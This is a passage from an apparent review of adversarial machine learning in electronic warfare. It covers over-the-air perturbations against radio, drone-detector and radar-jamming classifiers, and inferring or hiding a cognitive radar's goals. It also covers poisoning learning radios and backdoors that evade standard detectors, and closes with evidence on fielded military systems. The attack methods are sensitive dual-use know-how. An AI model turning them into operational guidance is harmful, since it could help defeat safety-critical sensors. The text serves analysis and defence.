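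Flowers and colleagues concluded that attacks by radio were possible and that designers of radio classifiers had to take them seriously. Their results also suggested a defence in which a receiver classifies the same signal several times, at slightly different timings and frequencies, and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. This requires extra computing power, which small military receivers may not have.

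### Attacks that account for the path

The simulated path in that study had no fading, which occurs when copies of a signal arrive by different routes and reinforce or cancel one another. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, added fading to a simulation in which a separate transmitter sends the perturbation. The receiver gets

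r = H_s x + H_a δ + n

where x is the sender's signal, δ the perturbation and n the noise. H_s and H_a describe the two paths, which alter the strength and phase of each sample. Earlier attacks in effect set H_a to 1. When Kim and colleagues sent such a perturbation through a fading path, at low power it did little more than no attack at all.

An attacker who knows H_a can try to undo it by dividing each sample by the path's effect on it. This restores the phase but wastes power on samples that barely get through. Suppose a perturbation has two samples and the attacker has 2 units of power. The path passes the first sample at full strength and the second at a tenth. To make both arrive equally strong, the attacker must send the second at ten times the amplitude of the first, which leaves each with an amplitude of only 0.14 on arrival. If the attacker instead puts nearly all the power into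 the first sample, it arrives at 1.41 and the second at 0.01. The resulting shift in the output of a linear classifier with equal weights is five times as large.

Kim and colleagues' most effective attacks multiply each sample of the perturbation by the complex conjugate of the path's effect, which corrects the phase and favours the samples that get through. These attacks fooled the classifier at much lower power than the attack that ignored the path.

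The attacker must know the target network, the exact signal at the receiver and the path to the receiver, and the perturbation must arrive synchronised with the signal. Kim and colleagues relaxed the knowledge requirements in turn. An attacker who knew the path but not the exact signal could still do well with a universal perturbation computed from 40 previously collected signals. An attacker who knew the exact signal but only the path's statistics did considerably worse. When the attacker also did not know the target network and used a surrogate with one extra layer, the attack at high power was about as weak as one that ignored the path.

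Cooperating radios can realistically know the path between them because they constantly measure it and report the result to each other. An attacker has no signal to measure from a receiver that only listens. A radar transmits, so a jammer could in principle estimate the path from the radar's pulses, although the estimate would go out of date as either side moved.

A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on another that the attacker's signal reached by a different path. Kim and colleagues designed a perturbation that fooled two receivers at once, but they needed to know both paths. A defender with several receivers in different places, some of them hidden, would therefore be harder to fool.

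### Perturbations sent by radio or cable

An attacker can instead try to compute a perturbation that works at any phase and timing. This is impossible against the linear classifier, because the perturbation's effect averages to zero over all phases. A practical signal classifier cannot be linear in this way, because the signals it has to recognise also arrive at arbitrary phases. It has to rely on features that do not change when the phase rotates, and a perturbation can target those features.

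In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues tested this with two software-defined radios, with US Navy funding. They computed universal perturbations while randomly changing the phase of the example signals, which they found crucial for transmission over a real path. The radios stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart. At 4 feet, accuracy was 3.7% lower than in simulation for attacked signals and 5.4% lower for clean ones, so the perturbations still worked after transmission through the air. However, a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which removed the tuning error that had weakened the attack in the 2019 simulations.

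*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev et al., 2025) describes a more demanding test. These detectors turn radio signals into a spectrogram, then use the kind of network that finds objects in photographs to draw a box around each drone's transmissions and identify the drone's model. Sites such as airports and power plants might use them. The attacker wants the detector to miss one model of drone but still report the others, so that nobody suspects a fault.

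Gazit and colleagues computed a waveform about half a millisecond long and played it in a continuous loop from a separate transmitter. They shifted it randomly in time during the computation so that it would not need to line up with the drone's signal, and limited its power to a tenth of that signal's (−10 dB). They recorded each situation with and without the attack, in an office with the drones switched on but idle, and ran five detectors on the recordings. The ranges below cover all five detectors.

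| Distance to receiver | Target drone missed, no attack | Target drone missed, under attack | Other drones missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 3.3–18.3% |

This is strong evidence that a computed perturbation can survive transmission from a separate source without phase alignment, but the test covered only one drone model and gave the attacker considerable help. The team computed the waveform using surrogates of all five detector designs, trained on a separate portion of the same collection of recordings. They also set the transmission power so that the perturbation reached the receiver at the level used in the digital tests. An attacker without access to the receiver would have to guess the power needed. The team does not report the power in watts or the number of trials.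 They compared the perturbation with random noise of equal power only in the digital tests, where the noise had almost no effect.

The attack succeeded by radio, but its digital results for other drones were less consistent. For one of those drones, average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector, stayed at 0.90 and 0.92 on two of the five detectors. For the drone used in the transmission tests, it fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.33 and 0.64 when the attacker had no surrogate model of the target detector's design.

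Transmitting interference outdoors is often illegal, so some researchers send signals through a channel emulator, a device that imitates fading and loss between two radios connected by cable. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) used one to study a system that authenticates Iridium communications satellites by the flaws in their transmitters. The system compares each message with a stored example and rejects those that differ too much. The researchers used data from real satellites and real attacker hardware, but transmitted nothing by radio.

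The team computed a jamming signal to make the system reject legitimate messages, then filtered it to a realistic bandwidth and rotated it to random phases. It caused half of the messages to fail when it was about 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite's signal. Ordinary noise did the same at about 3 dB weaker, so even at 30 dB the computed signal needed roughly 500 times less power than noise. Fading and the lack of phase alignment made little difference. The attacker had the model's weights, which the system's developers have published, and could time the jamming to overlap the start of each message.

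Impersonating a satellite was harder than disrupting its identification, and depended more on the signal's path to the receiver. The attacker's radio adds its own flaws to a replayed message, so Smailes and colleagues trained a network to cancel them in advance. They measured the result by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of messages. A rate of 50% is equivalent to guessing. With a clear line of sight, the correction raised the rate from 26.4% to 39.8%. In a simulated dense city with no line of sight, the rate rose only from 26.4% to 26.5%.

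### A simulated attack on radars that recognise jamming

Radar involves a processing step that ordinary communications classification does not. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, tests whether a perturbation added to a jammer's false echoes can survive this step. If the classifier mislabels the jamming, the radar might apply the wrong countermeasure and keep tracking the false targets.

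The team made the perturbation tolerant of changes in timing and phase while computing it. At each step, the software cuts the signal into three pieces at random points, shifts each piece slightly in time, and either rotates its phase or adds noise. It averages the gradient over ten such versions, so a change that helps only at one exact position or phase contributes little to the average. Cutting the signal also keeps the perturbation from depending on patterns specific to one network. Without the cuts, the attack's average success rate on unseen models was 47%.

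With them, it was 67%, about ten percentage points higher than with the best existing method. This is the average over all 72 pairings of nine networks, each serving as the surrogate for attacks on the other eight. Results varied widely with the design of the two networks. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent ones 77% of the time and transformers, which relate every part of a signal to every other part, 53% of the time. Perturbations computed on recurrent networks fooled transformers 43% of the time.

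"Unseen" here means a different network design. The team trained and tested on simulated signals because real military recordings are classified. All nine networks used the same ten types of jamming and the same signal format, which a real jammer would have to guess.

To test timing and phase, the team shifted the attacked signals by up to 30 of their 2,000 samples and rotated them through every possible angle. The test used 256 signals on which the attack had already worked, so the attack's 100% success rate shows only that the changes did not undo any successes. The shifts and rotations moved the false echoes and the perturbation together, which is a fair model of a jammer that sends both from one antenna but removes the phase error in the linear example. Older attacks without built-in tolerance to such changes still succeeded at least about 72% of the time in the same test.

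The study then examined the matched filter, which a radar uses to pull weak echoes out of noise. The filter slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the received signal, multiplies the two sample by sample and adds up the products. If an echo of 100 samples, each of amplitude 1, lines up with the copy, the products add up to 100. Random noise of the same strength adds up to only about 10, because most of it cancels, so the filter improves the ratio of echo power to noise power by a factor of 100, or 20 dB. For the simulated radar, this factor is the pulse's duration times its bandwidth, 20 microseconds times 10 MHz, which is 200, or about 23 dB.

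The false echoes came through this filter at full strength, as a jammer needs them to, and the highest peak lost 0.000 dB in the example shown. The perturbation does not resemble the pulse, so the filter spread it out as background, which rose by 5.8 dB, to nearly four times its original power.

The team considers this rise harmless because it falls within the tolerance of the radar's constant false alarm rate detector. This detector measures the background around each point and reports a target only if the point's power exceeds the background by a set factor. With a factor of 10 and a background of 1, it reports an echo of power 30. If the background rises to 3.8, the threshold becomes 38 and the detector misses the echo. It would still report the strongest false targets, but it might miss weaker ones, and an operator might notice the change. The team did not run a detector to check this.

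The paper also tested the classifier and the matched filter separately. Its classifier works on the signal before filtering, and it gives no success rate for a classifier that works on the filtered output. Such a classifier would receive a perturbation much weaker relative to the false echoes.

The team ran the entire evaluation in simulation. It lists tests on software-defined radios as future work, along with echoes from terrain and the Doppler effects of fast manoeuvres. It also acknowledges that the computation is too slow for combat. Each perturbation took 0.8 seconds on average, long enough for a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second to send 800. A jammer could prepare perturbations in advance for an expected waveform, but a radar that changed its waveform from pulse to pulse would make them obsolete.

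### How far the tests are from combat

The drone test used the most realistic transmission, and the radar study is closest to a military task, but neither involved movement. A drone in flight changes its distance and orientation, and its radio may hop between channels, but Gazit and colleagues prevented hopping by fixing the target's channel. The emulator reproduced a difficult signal path, but the test included no opponent who could retune the receiver or switch to another sensor.

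Distance can weaken an attack even if the perturbation travels with the signal. Suppose a drone's signal reaches a detector 15 dB above the noise, carrying a perturbation 10 dB weaker, or 5 dB above the noise. At twice the distance in open air, both lose 6 dB, which leaves the signal 9 dB above the noise and the perturbation 1 dB below it. Sandler and colleagues found in simulation that enough noise erased the effect of their universal patterns. The satellite jamming worked even though it was far weaker than the noise, probably because a system that recognises minute transmitter flaws is unusually sensitive. The range at which an attack fails will therefore differ between classifiers, and tests at 3 to 7 metres cannot establish what it is.

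Most of these studies also measure success one signal at a time, but a radar or drone detector usually has many signals to classify. If a jamming classifier with ten labels is wrong on 67% of pulses and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each wrong label gets about 7% of the pulses and the correct one gets 33%. A simple vote over enough pulses would then recover the right answer. But if the errors all fall on the same wrong label, the vote would pick that label, making the deception more reliable. The radar study gives some reason to expect errors to concentrate in this way, since its perturbations moved signals into compact groups inside the target networks, but it did not test a sequence of pulses.

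## Models of repeated probing and poisoned training data

Opponents in electronic warfare often meet more than once. An aircraft that passes the same radar every week can vary its manoeuvres and record how the radar adjusts. The radar's operators can save the aircraft's signals to train their next classifier. Each side can also try to make the other learn something false. Researchers have studied such contests mostly with mathematical models and simulations, so the results depend heavily on assumptions about what each side can observe and control.

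### Inferring a radar's goals

A radar has to divide limited power and time. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent could work out a radar's goal by watching how it divides them. They call a radar "cognitive" if it maximises a fixed measure of success, its utility, within a budget. An opponent who knew the utility could predict the radar's next settings and prepare jamming for them.

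The method comes from economics, where Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, gives a test of whether a shopper's purchases fit one stable set of preferences. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less reveals a preference for the first. If the shopper later buys the second basket when the first would have cost less, the two purchases contradict each other.

In the radar version, a drone's manoeuvres take the place of prices. The probe α lists how strongly the drone manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and the response β lists how precisely the radar chooses to measure each component. With two components, the budget is

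α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ ≤ 1

Suppose the drone's first probe sets costs of (1, 0.5) and its second sets costs of (0.5, 1). The radar responds with (0.2, 1.6) and then (1.6, 0.2). Each response uses the whole budget of 1, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. At the first costs, the second response would have cost 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, and the first response would have cost the same at the second costs. Each response was therefore over budget when the radar chose the other, so one fixed utility can explain both.

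Now suppose the radar responds with (0.8, 0.4) and then (0.4, 0.8). Each again costs 1, but each would have cost only 0.8 on the other occasion. The first choice reveals that the radar prefers (0.8, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8), and the second reveals the opposite. No fixed utility that rises with precision can explain both choices.

With more probes, a contradiction can run through a longer loop of choices. Afriat's theorem covers all such loops with one set of inequalities. The responses fit a single utility exactly when there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of occasions k and s,

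φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k)

Here φ_k is the utility of the response on occasion k, and λ_k is the value of a little extra budget. In the first example, the right-hand side is 0.7λ in both directions, so equal values of φ work. In the second, it is −0.2λ in both directions, which would make each response worth less than the other. Linear programming can check thousands of these inequalities. Any solution yields a utility that fits the data, though many different utilities usually fit.

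*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains how to predict the radar's next response by ruling out any that would contradict its earlier ones. Suppose that, after the consistent pair above, the drone sets costs of (2, 0.25). The budget allows the radar's first number to be anything up to 0.5, but a value of one third or more would contradict its first response, so the two observations rule out a third of the range.

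However, two observations are weak evidence that the radar has a fixed goal. A radar that picked its responses at random along the budget line would pass this two-probe test eight times in nine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 50 random probes in their simulations. Random responses failed with high probability, while radars that maximised the product of the two precisions, their sum, or a weighted product all passed. The theorem guarantees that those radars pass, because the researchers programmed them to maximise a utility.

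Measurement errors alone can create contradictions. To allow for them, the researchers find the smallest slack that removes every contradiction when added to the comparisons. In the failed example, this slack is 0.2. They then simulate the range of discrepancies that errors alone could cause. If 0.2 is well within that range, the observer cannot rule out a fixed utility.

They tried this test on a radar that divided its time among three targets over 20 rounds. When the observer's measurements were accurate, the test easily distinguished a radar with a goal from one that acted at random. With noisier measurements, it began to misclassify the random radar as one with a goal. Choosing probes based on earlier responses substantially reduced this error.

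### What the observer needs to know

The drone must infer the precision settings from the radar pulses it receives, and it must know the form of the radar's budget. Krishnamurthy and colleagues derive the budget from the Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, so a radar with a different tracker or further constraints would require a different test. The version with several targets is less demanding, because each target can carry a detector and estimate how much of the time the beam points at it.

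Fifty probes may also take too long. The model assumes that the tracker settles after each change in the drone's manoeuvres. If settling took ten seconds, the drone would have to keep manoeuvring in the radar's view for more than eight minutes, within range of any weapons the radar guides.

The radar's goals also have to stay the same. If a radar switched from searching to guiding a missile after the first probe, it could produce the contradictory responses (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) even though each served a sensible goal. A system that learns during the mission might drift from one goal to another, making early observations misleading. Krishnamurthy describes several measures of how closely a set of responses fits one utility. The simplest is the largest share of responses that are consistent with each other, which is one half in the failed example. A share of 90% would suggest a stable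 goal with a few exceptions. However, finding the largest consistent set can take impractically long when there are many responses.

### Hiding the goal

A radar can make its goal harder to infer by responding slightly worse than it could. For example, a radar whose utility is β₁^(2/3) + β₂^(2/3) has best responses of (0.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.2) to the two probes, each with a utility of 1.71. If it responds with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), its utility falls by 8%, to 1.57. These responses still pass the test, but each would have needed a budget of only 1.1 under the other probe, compared with 1.7 for the best responses, so a small measurement error could change the result. Responding with (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) would fail the test and lower the radar's utility by 18%.

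In *Meta-Cognition*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) present an algorithm that makes this trade-off. A weight, λ, sets the priority of confusing the observer relative to the radar's own performance. They simulated 20 probes with three components each and an observer with noisy measurements. The table shows the results for observer tests designed to wrongly conclude that a radar has no fixed goal at most 5% or 20% of the time.

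| Weight λ | Observer's error rate, 5% limit | Radar's loss, 5% limit | Observer's error rate, 20% limit | Radar's loss, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 | 36% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 | 61% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 | 83% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.4 |

The last step towards complete concealment quadruples the loss against the observer with the 20% limit. The loss against the other observer falls at that step, although the paper reports that it rises with λ. The algorithm finds only local optima, so it may have missed a better solution at 10,000. Pattanayak and colleagues do not give the loss in a unit that shows its effect on target tracking.

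The error rates are also probably too favourable to the radar. They count how often the radar's true utility fails the test. A real observer doesn't know the true utility and would accept any utility that fits, so the observer's test should reject the radar less often than the table suggests.

In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry also studied an observer who already knows the radar's goal and wants to discover its resource limits. The radar hides its limits by departing from them slightly, and better concealment requires a larger departure. Operators could allow this if they had set the limit themselves, for example to make the radar harder to detect, but a radar cannot exceed a physical limit such as its amplifier's maximum power.

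The hiding method in the longer paper, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), also requires the radar to know its opponent's method of inference, and it assumes that the opponent doesn't know the radar is hiding anything. An opponent who suspected it might look for responses that nearly fit one goal, instead of requiring a perfect fit. The team leaves the contest between a hiding radar and a suspicious opponent to future work, partly because it may have no single stable outcome.

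### Radios and jammers that learn by trial

Some radios and jammers choose their actions by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a reward for each and gradually favours those with the highest rewards. An anti-jamming radio might learn which channel delivers the most messages. A jammer cannot directly detect whether a message arrived, so it might learn from indirect signs, such as the sender repeating a message or changing channel. In both cases the opponent controls part of the reward and can use it to train the system to choose worse actions.

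In a toy model, a radio keeps a score for each of two channels and uses the one with the higher score. After each block of messages, it moves the score of the channel it used a fifth of the way towards the share of messages delivered in that block. Channel A normally delivers 90% of messages and channel B 60%, so the scores start at 0.9 and 0.6. An attacker sees the radio using A and jams that channel completely for two blocks. A's score falls to 0.72 and then to 0.576, and the radio switches to B.

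The attacker can now stop transmitting, and the radio will go on delivering a third fewer messages than before until it tries A again. One clean block on A would raise its score to 0.64 and return the radio to A. If the radio retries A every twentieth block, the attacker can keep it on B by jamming only that block, whereas ordinary jamming of A would have to be continuous. More frequent retries would force the attacker to jam more often, but the radio would also lose more messages whenever A really was jammed.

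A radio can mislead a learning jammer in the same way. If the jammer treats silence as success, the radio can fall silent whenever the jammer attacks an unimportant channel and keep transmitting when the jammer attacks the important one. The jammer then learns to waste its power on the unimportant channel. These examples only illustrate the mechanism. A real system has more channels and may record when interference began, which would help it detect the pattern.

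An opponent might also work out what a system is trying to learn while it is still learning. Krishnamurthy's method estimates a reward that changes over time, so the system's goals need not be stable. The observer needs the settings that the learner tries and noisy measurements of its gradients, which are estimates of how to change the settings to increase the reward. A radar doesn't broadcast its gradients, so an opponent would have to reconstruct them from changes in the radar's transmissions.

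### Poisoning a record of the spectrum

A radio that shares a channel with others has to judge whether the channel is free before it transmits. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, mentions an attack on classifiers trained to do this. The attacker infers how the classifier behaves, then either misleads it during use or poisons its training data.

Poisoning could work as follows. Suppose a radio measures the energy on a channel, sends a test message, and labels the measurement "idle" if the message gets through. Idle measurements average 1 and busy ones average 5, so the radio sets its threshold halfway between them, at 3. The attacker transmits during some measurements and stops before the test message. A quarter of the idle measurements now read 9 instead of 1, which raises the idle average to 3 and the threshold to 4. After retraining, the radio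 treats a busy channel with an energy of 3.5 as free and transmits over another user's signal.

The damage outlasts the attack only if the radio retrains on measurements taken during it. Using the median of the idle measurements instead of the average would also defeat this version of the attack, because the median would still be 1 and the threshold would stay at 3. More complex classifiers have no equally simple remedy, because the harmful examples may not look extreme.

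Never retraining the classifier would prevent this kind of poisoning but leave it unable to recognise new signals. The overview notes that complete retraining takes substantial resources and that training only on new signals can make a model forget the old ones. One compromise slows changes to selected parameters so that the model retains what it learned earlier. This might also limit the harm from a brief burst of poisoned data, but it would not stop an attacker who supplies poisoned data slowly and steadily.

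### Backdoors in modulation classifiers

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular distortion, to a small share of the training signals and gives those signals a chosen label. During training, the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It still classifies clean signals correctly, so testing its accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor.

Suppose training on poisoned data leads a linear classifier to give the trigger a weight of −4. A hostile signal without the trigger keeps its score of 1.5, because −4 times zero adds nothing. A trigger of strength 0.5 lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the signal hostile. The attacker needs no new calculation for each signal, unlike in most of the evasion attacks described earlier.

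Most earlier studies of radio backdoors assumed an attacker who edits a stored dataset. That attacker would have to get past the owner's security, and the owner might restore a clean copy after noticing the intrusion. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, which Younes Salmi and Hanna Bogucka first presented in 2025, describes an attack that creates the trigger before the signal is sent. Power amplifiers clip any part of a signal above a certain amplitude. The attacker raises the amplitude of samples already close to this limit until they cross it, and the amplifier's distortion becomes the trigger.

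Salmi and Bogucka simulated 10,000 short blocks of signal in 11 modulations. With the signal 8 dB above the noise, poisoning 5% of the blocks made the trigger work about 95% of the time. Two earlier attacks had to poison 12% and 15% of the blocks to do as well. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92% as the signal varied from 8 dB below the noise to 10 dB above it. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of an unpoisoned model's.

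The researchers tried three defences, and all of them failed:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes signals into each label and suspects any label that needs an unusually small one. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor, and every label scored between 0.92 and 1.13.
- STRIP disturbs each incoming signal at random. The label of a triggered signal should hardly change, but in this test labels varied about as much with the trigger as without it. Confidence in detection was below 54%.
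- Activation clustering looks for separate groups in the model's internal values. A separation score above 0.4 would have revealed the triggered signals, and the result was about 0.07.

The amplifier and the radio path were both simulated, despite the word "physical". The attacker activates the backdoor by sending an estimated trigger at the same time as someone else's signal. The researchers added the trigger directly to the test signals and relied on an earlier study for the claim that fading would not weaken it. Kim and colleagues found that fading could ruin a weak evasion perturbation, so this claim needs a test with real transmitters. The attacker also needs access to the amplifier, because estimating the trigger involves feeding signals through it and recording the output.

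In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) looked for the best place in a signal to put a backdoor trigger. They divided each signal into short windows, replaced windows at random to find the one that most affected the classifier's answer, and put the trigger there. Their attacker has the training data but does not know the model's design or parameters. Finding the window still requires a model's outputs, so an attacker who poisons the data before training would presumably need a surrogate model.

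Against a convolutional network, the trigger worked 68.7% of the time when the signal was 16 dB below the noise and 80.3% when it was 16 dB above. An older attack worked 41.4% and 80.5% of the time, so the new method did better only on the weaker signal. At that level the noise has about 40 times the signal's power, and a classifier has little usable signal even without an attack. The poisoned models kept their accuracy on signals without the trigger.

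The paper's poisoning ratio of about 4% is the share of samples altered within a signal, 20 out of 512. The paper does not state what share of the training signals contained the trigger, so the 4% cannot be compared with the 5% in the earlier study. The attack evaded the same three defences, and activation clustering detected it only 8.15% of the time. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP match those published for the earlier, different trigger, so it is unclear whether they are independent evidence.

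### Getting poisoned signals into the training set

Both studies assume that the attacker can change labels as well as signals, which is a large assumption in electronic warfare. An enemy controls what its radars transmit, but the analysts who record the transmissions assign the labels. To change the labels too, the attacker would need an insider, a compromised data supplier or access to the system that stores the data.

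Defenders can also look for changed labels. If 5% of the training signals have false labels, 100 signals chosen at random have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. An expert or a conventional classifier might then notice that the signal doesn't match its label. The 2025 attack may be even easier to catch, because its dataset labels every sample separately and the attacker relabels only those near the amplifier's limit. A poisoned block would therefore contain two different labels, which a simple program could detect.

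An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the labels correct. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes such an attack and proposes activation clustering to check the training data for it. A military version might need no access to the opponent's computers. An air force could add a faint marker to its weather radars' transmissions for months, and the opponent's analysts would correctly label the signals as weather radar. If a classifier trained on those signals came to rely on the marker, the air force could later use it to disguise a targeting radar as a weather radar.

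That plan would work only if the opponent recorded the marked signals, preserved the marker during processing and trained on enough of those signals. The model would also have to learn the marker, even though it could recognise weather radars by many other features. The attacker could not easily check any of this before relying on the plan in combat.

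## What is known about military systems in service

Hardly anyone outside the armed forces and their contractors knows which trained models, if any, a military aircraft carries, whereas researchers who attack a signal classifier in a laboratory know which model they are attacking. Outsiders have to rely on contract announcements, official tests and accounts of combat, each of which is incomplete in a different way.

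### Contracts and announcements

The clearest public case of machine learning in a front-line EW aircraft is an upgrade that the US Navy is still buying for the EA-18G Growler, a carrier-based jet that locates and jams enemy radars and radios. According to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025), the Navy says a new processing unit will use machine learning against agile, adaptive and unknown radars. In March 2026 the Navy gave Boeing a $60.1 million order for this phase of the upgrade. The work should finish by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026). The upgrade also includes new receivers, computers and satellite links, so the price does not show how much the Navy is spending on machine learning.

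Other American projects are smaller or less clearly described. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a $6.4 million Air Force contract from 2024 for software that groups millions of radar pulses and picks out signals missing from the threat library. Northrop Grumman is developing algorithms to detect signals barely above the noise. The magazine mentions "AI and advanced analytics" for an Army system that protects vehicles from jamming, but it does not explain what a trained model would do.

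Announcements of this kind tend to exaggerate. The magazine's editor writes that AI and machine learning "play heavy roles in EW today", but also reports that cognitive tools have not reached full operational use. Defense One (2026) writes that AI and machine learning "are said to be a growing element" of the Growler's jamming, but it names no source, and the phrase could refer to the planned upgrade. Companies gain by calling their software AI, and they have little reason to announce that a trained model did worse than the library it was meant to replace. Secrecy can lead to underestimates, since a country can field a learned system without telling anyone. American contracts also reveal little about what Russia, China or European countries have fielded.

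None of these descriptions establishes that a system in service retrains itself during missions. The Navy wants the Growler to respond to unknown signals on its own, but a model with fixed weights could do that. Haigh defines a cognitive system as one that learns after deployment, and in June 2026 she was still advising developers to approach that goal in small steps. So it is unclear whether an enemy could poison any fielded system during a mission.

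### Official tests

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has less reason than a manufacturer to praise a product. Its report for the 2025 fiscal year, *F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler*, mostly describes missing evidence about the Growler's software. The Navy found several problems during testing and released three new versions to fix them. It then lacked the money for the last Growler tests, and DOT&E could not assess the final version's performance. A year earlier, DOT&E reported that the Navy had fielded one release in April 2024 without any dedicated operational test, and another that September before its tests were complete.

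These gaps show how little public testing supports the aircraft's software, even before the machine-learning upgrade arrives. They are not evidence that a trained model failed, because DOT&E does not mention machine learning in its 2025 account. DOT&E plans to issue its full evaluation as a classified report. That is understandable, because an enemy could use a list of the radars that the Growler fails to jam, but it keeps the most useful results from outsiders.

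A system that learned in flight would be even harder to test. Haigh argues that testers would have to validate the learning process, because the model they approved would change after deployment. They would need to measure how quickly the system learns from new examples and how well it estimates its own uncertainty. Meanwhile, the Navy is switching from releasing Growler software every two years to releasing it every year, which leaves less time for each round of tests.

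### Reports from combat

NAVAIR, the command that buys the US Navy's aircraft, announced that a Growler squadron had used a new jamming pod in combat in 2024. Janes says the later processing unit uses machine learning, but mentions only digital software and electronically steered antennas in the pod. The pod's use in combat is therefore not evidence that electronic warfare systems using machine learning have worked in war.

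*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports testimony about the war with Iran by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command. He said his staff used AI tools to convert top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and send it to cockpits and drone operators. He said this took two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people did it, and that data showed the tools had saved many aircraft over 60 days.

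The tool passes on warnings but does not classify or jam signals itself, so it is not a cognitive EW system. Conley did not give the data behind his claim. Any estimate of how many aircraft the tool saved depends on how many the US would have lost without it, and Conley, as a commander defending his programme before senators, is not a neutral judge of that.

Public reporting on Ukraine contains more about AI in drones than about AI in jammers. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes a prediction that the system with more data and a better understanding of it would gain the advantage, but the prediction does not identify any EW equipment that uses a trained model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) cites reporting from Ukraine on drones that recognise targets on video and gun turrets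 that aim automatically, both of which apply machine learning to camera images. Jamming makes such drones more attractive, because a drone that can finish its mission alone does not need a radio link to its operator.

### RAND's study of adversarial attacks

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2022) examined whether adversarial attacks would be practical in war. In its scenario, an enemy tries to hide something valuable from US forces, which search with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications and use trained models to screen all three. To edit the sensor data directly, the enemy would first have to break into a military network, where it could also carry out more destructive attacks. The researchers therefore assumed that the enemy could change only physical objects and its own transmissions.

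They first measured how much an attacker needs to know. A small network that labelled everyday images was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced its accuracy to 18%, though the team suspected that the network was easy to imitate because the images were so uniform.

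In the first physical case, a drone flying as high as 400 feet (120 m) filmed a Jeep carrying printed patterns. The team computed the patterns with full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer resolve them. Hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field.

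The team also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would fail to hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is probably wrong because the same pattern appears in each frame at nearly the same angle.

The second case used simulated radar images. A one-foot metal reflector in the middle of each vehicle cut the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining on images with these reflectors restored it to 56%. The team pointed out that a jammer with a digital memory could insert false information that would also deceive human analysts. An enemy with that equipment would gain little from a perturbation that fools only the model.

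In the third case, voice recognition, a model that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a computed perturbation, 56% with added static and 32% with a slightly lower sampling rate. However, the team had computed the perturbation to fool transcription software, so this was a weak test of how well a perturbation designed against speaker identification could work. When the team sent recordings by radio, noise stopped the transcription software from working even on unaltered clips.

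Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because attackers would need too much knowledge, many delivery methods were impractical, and simpler methods often worked better. The team's own image experiment gives some evidence against the first reason, since the attacker with no knowledge did almost as much damage as the one with full knowledge.

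They recommended combining several kinds of sensors but warned about how to do it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian even though it had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. Its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier path each time.

RAND's conclusion does not cover the classifiers that EW depends on most. The team left out the interception of radar signals, partly to keep the report unclassified. They also left out decoys, which are meant to produce false detections rather than hide something real.

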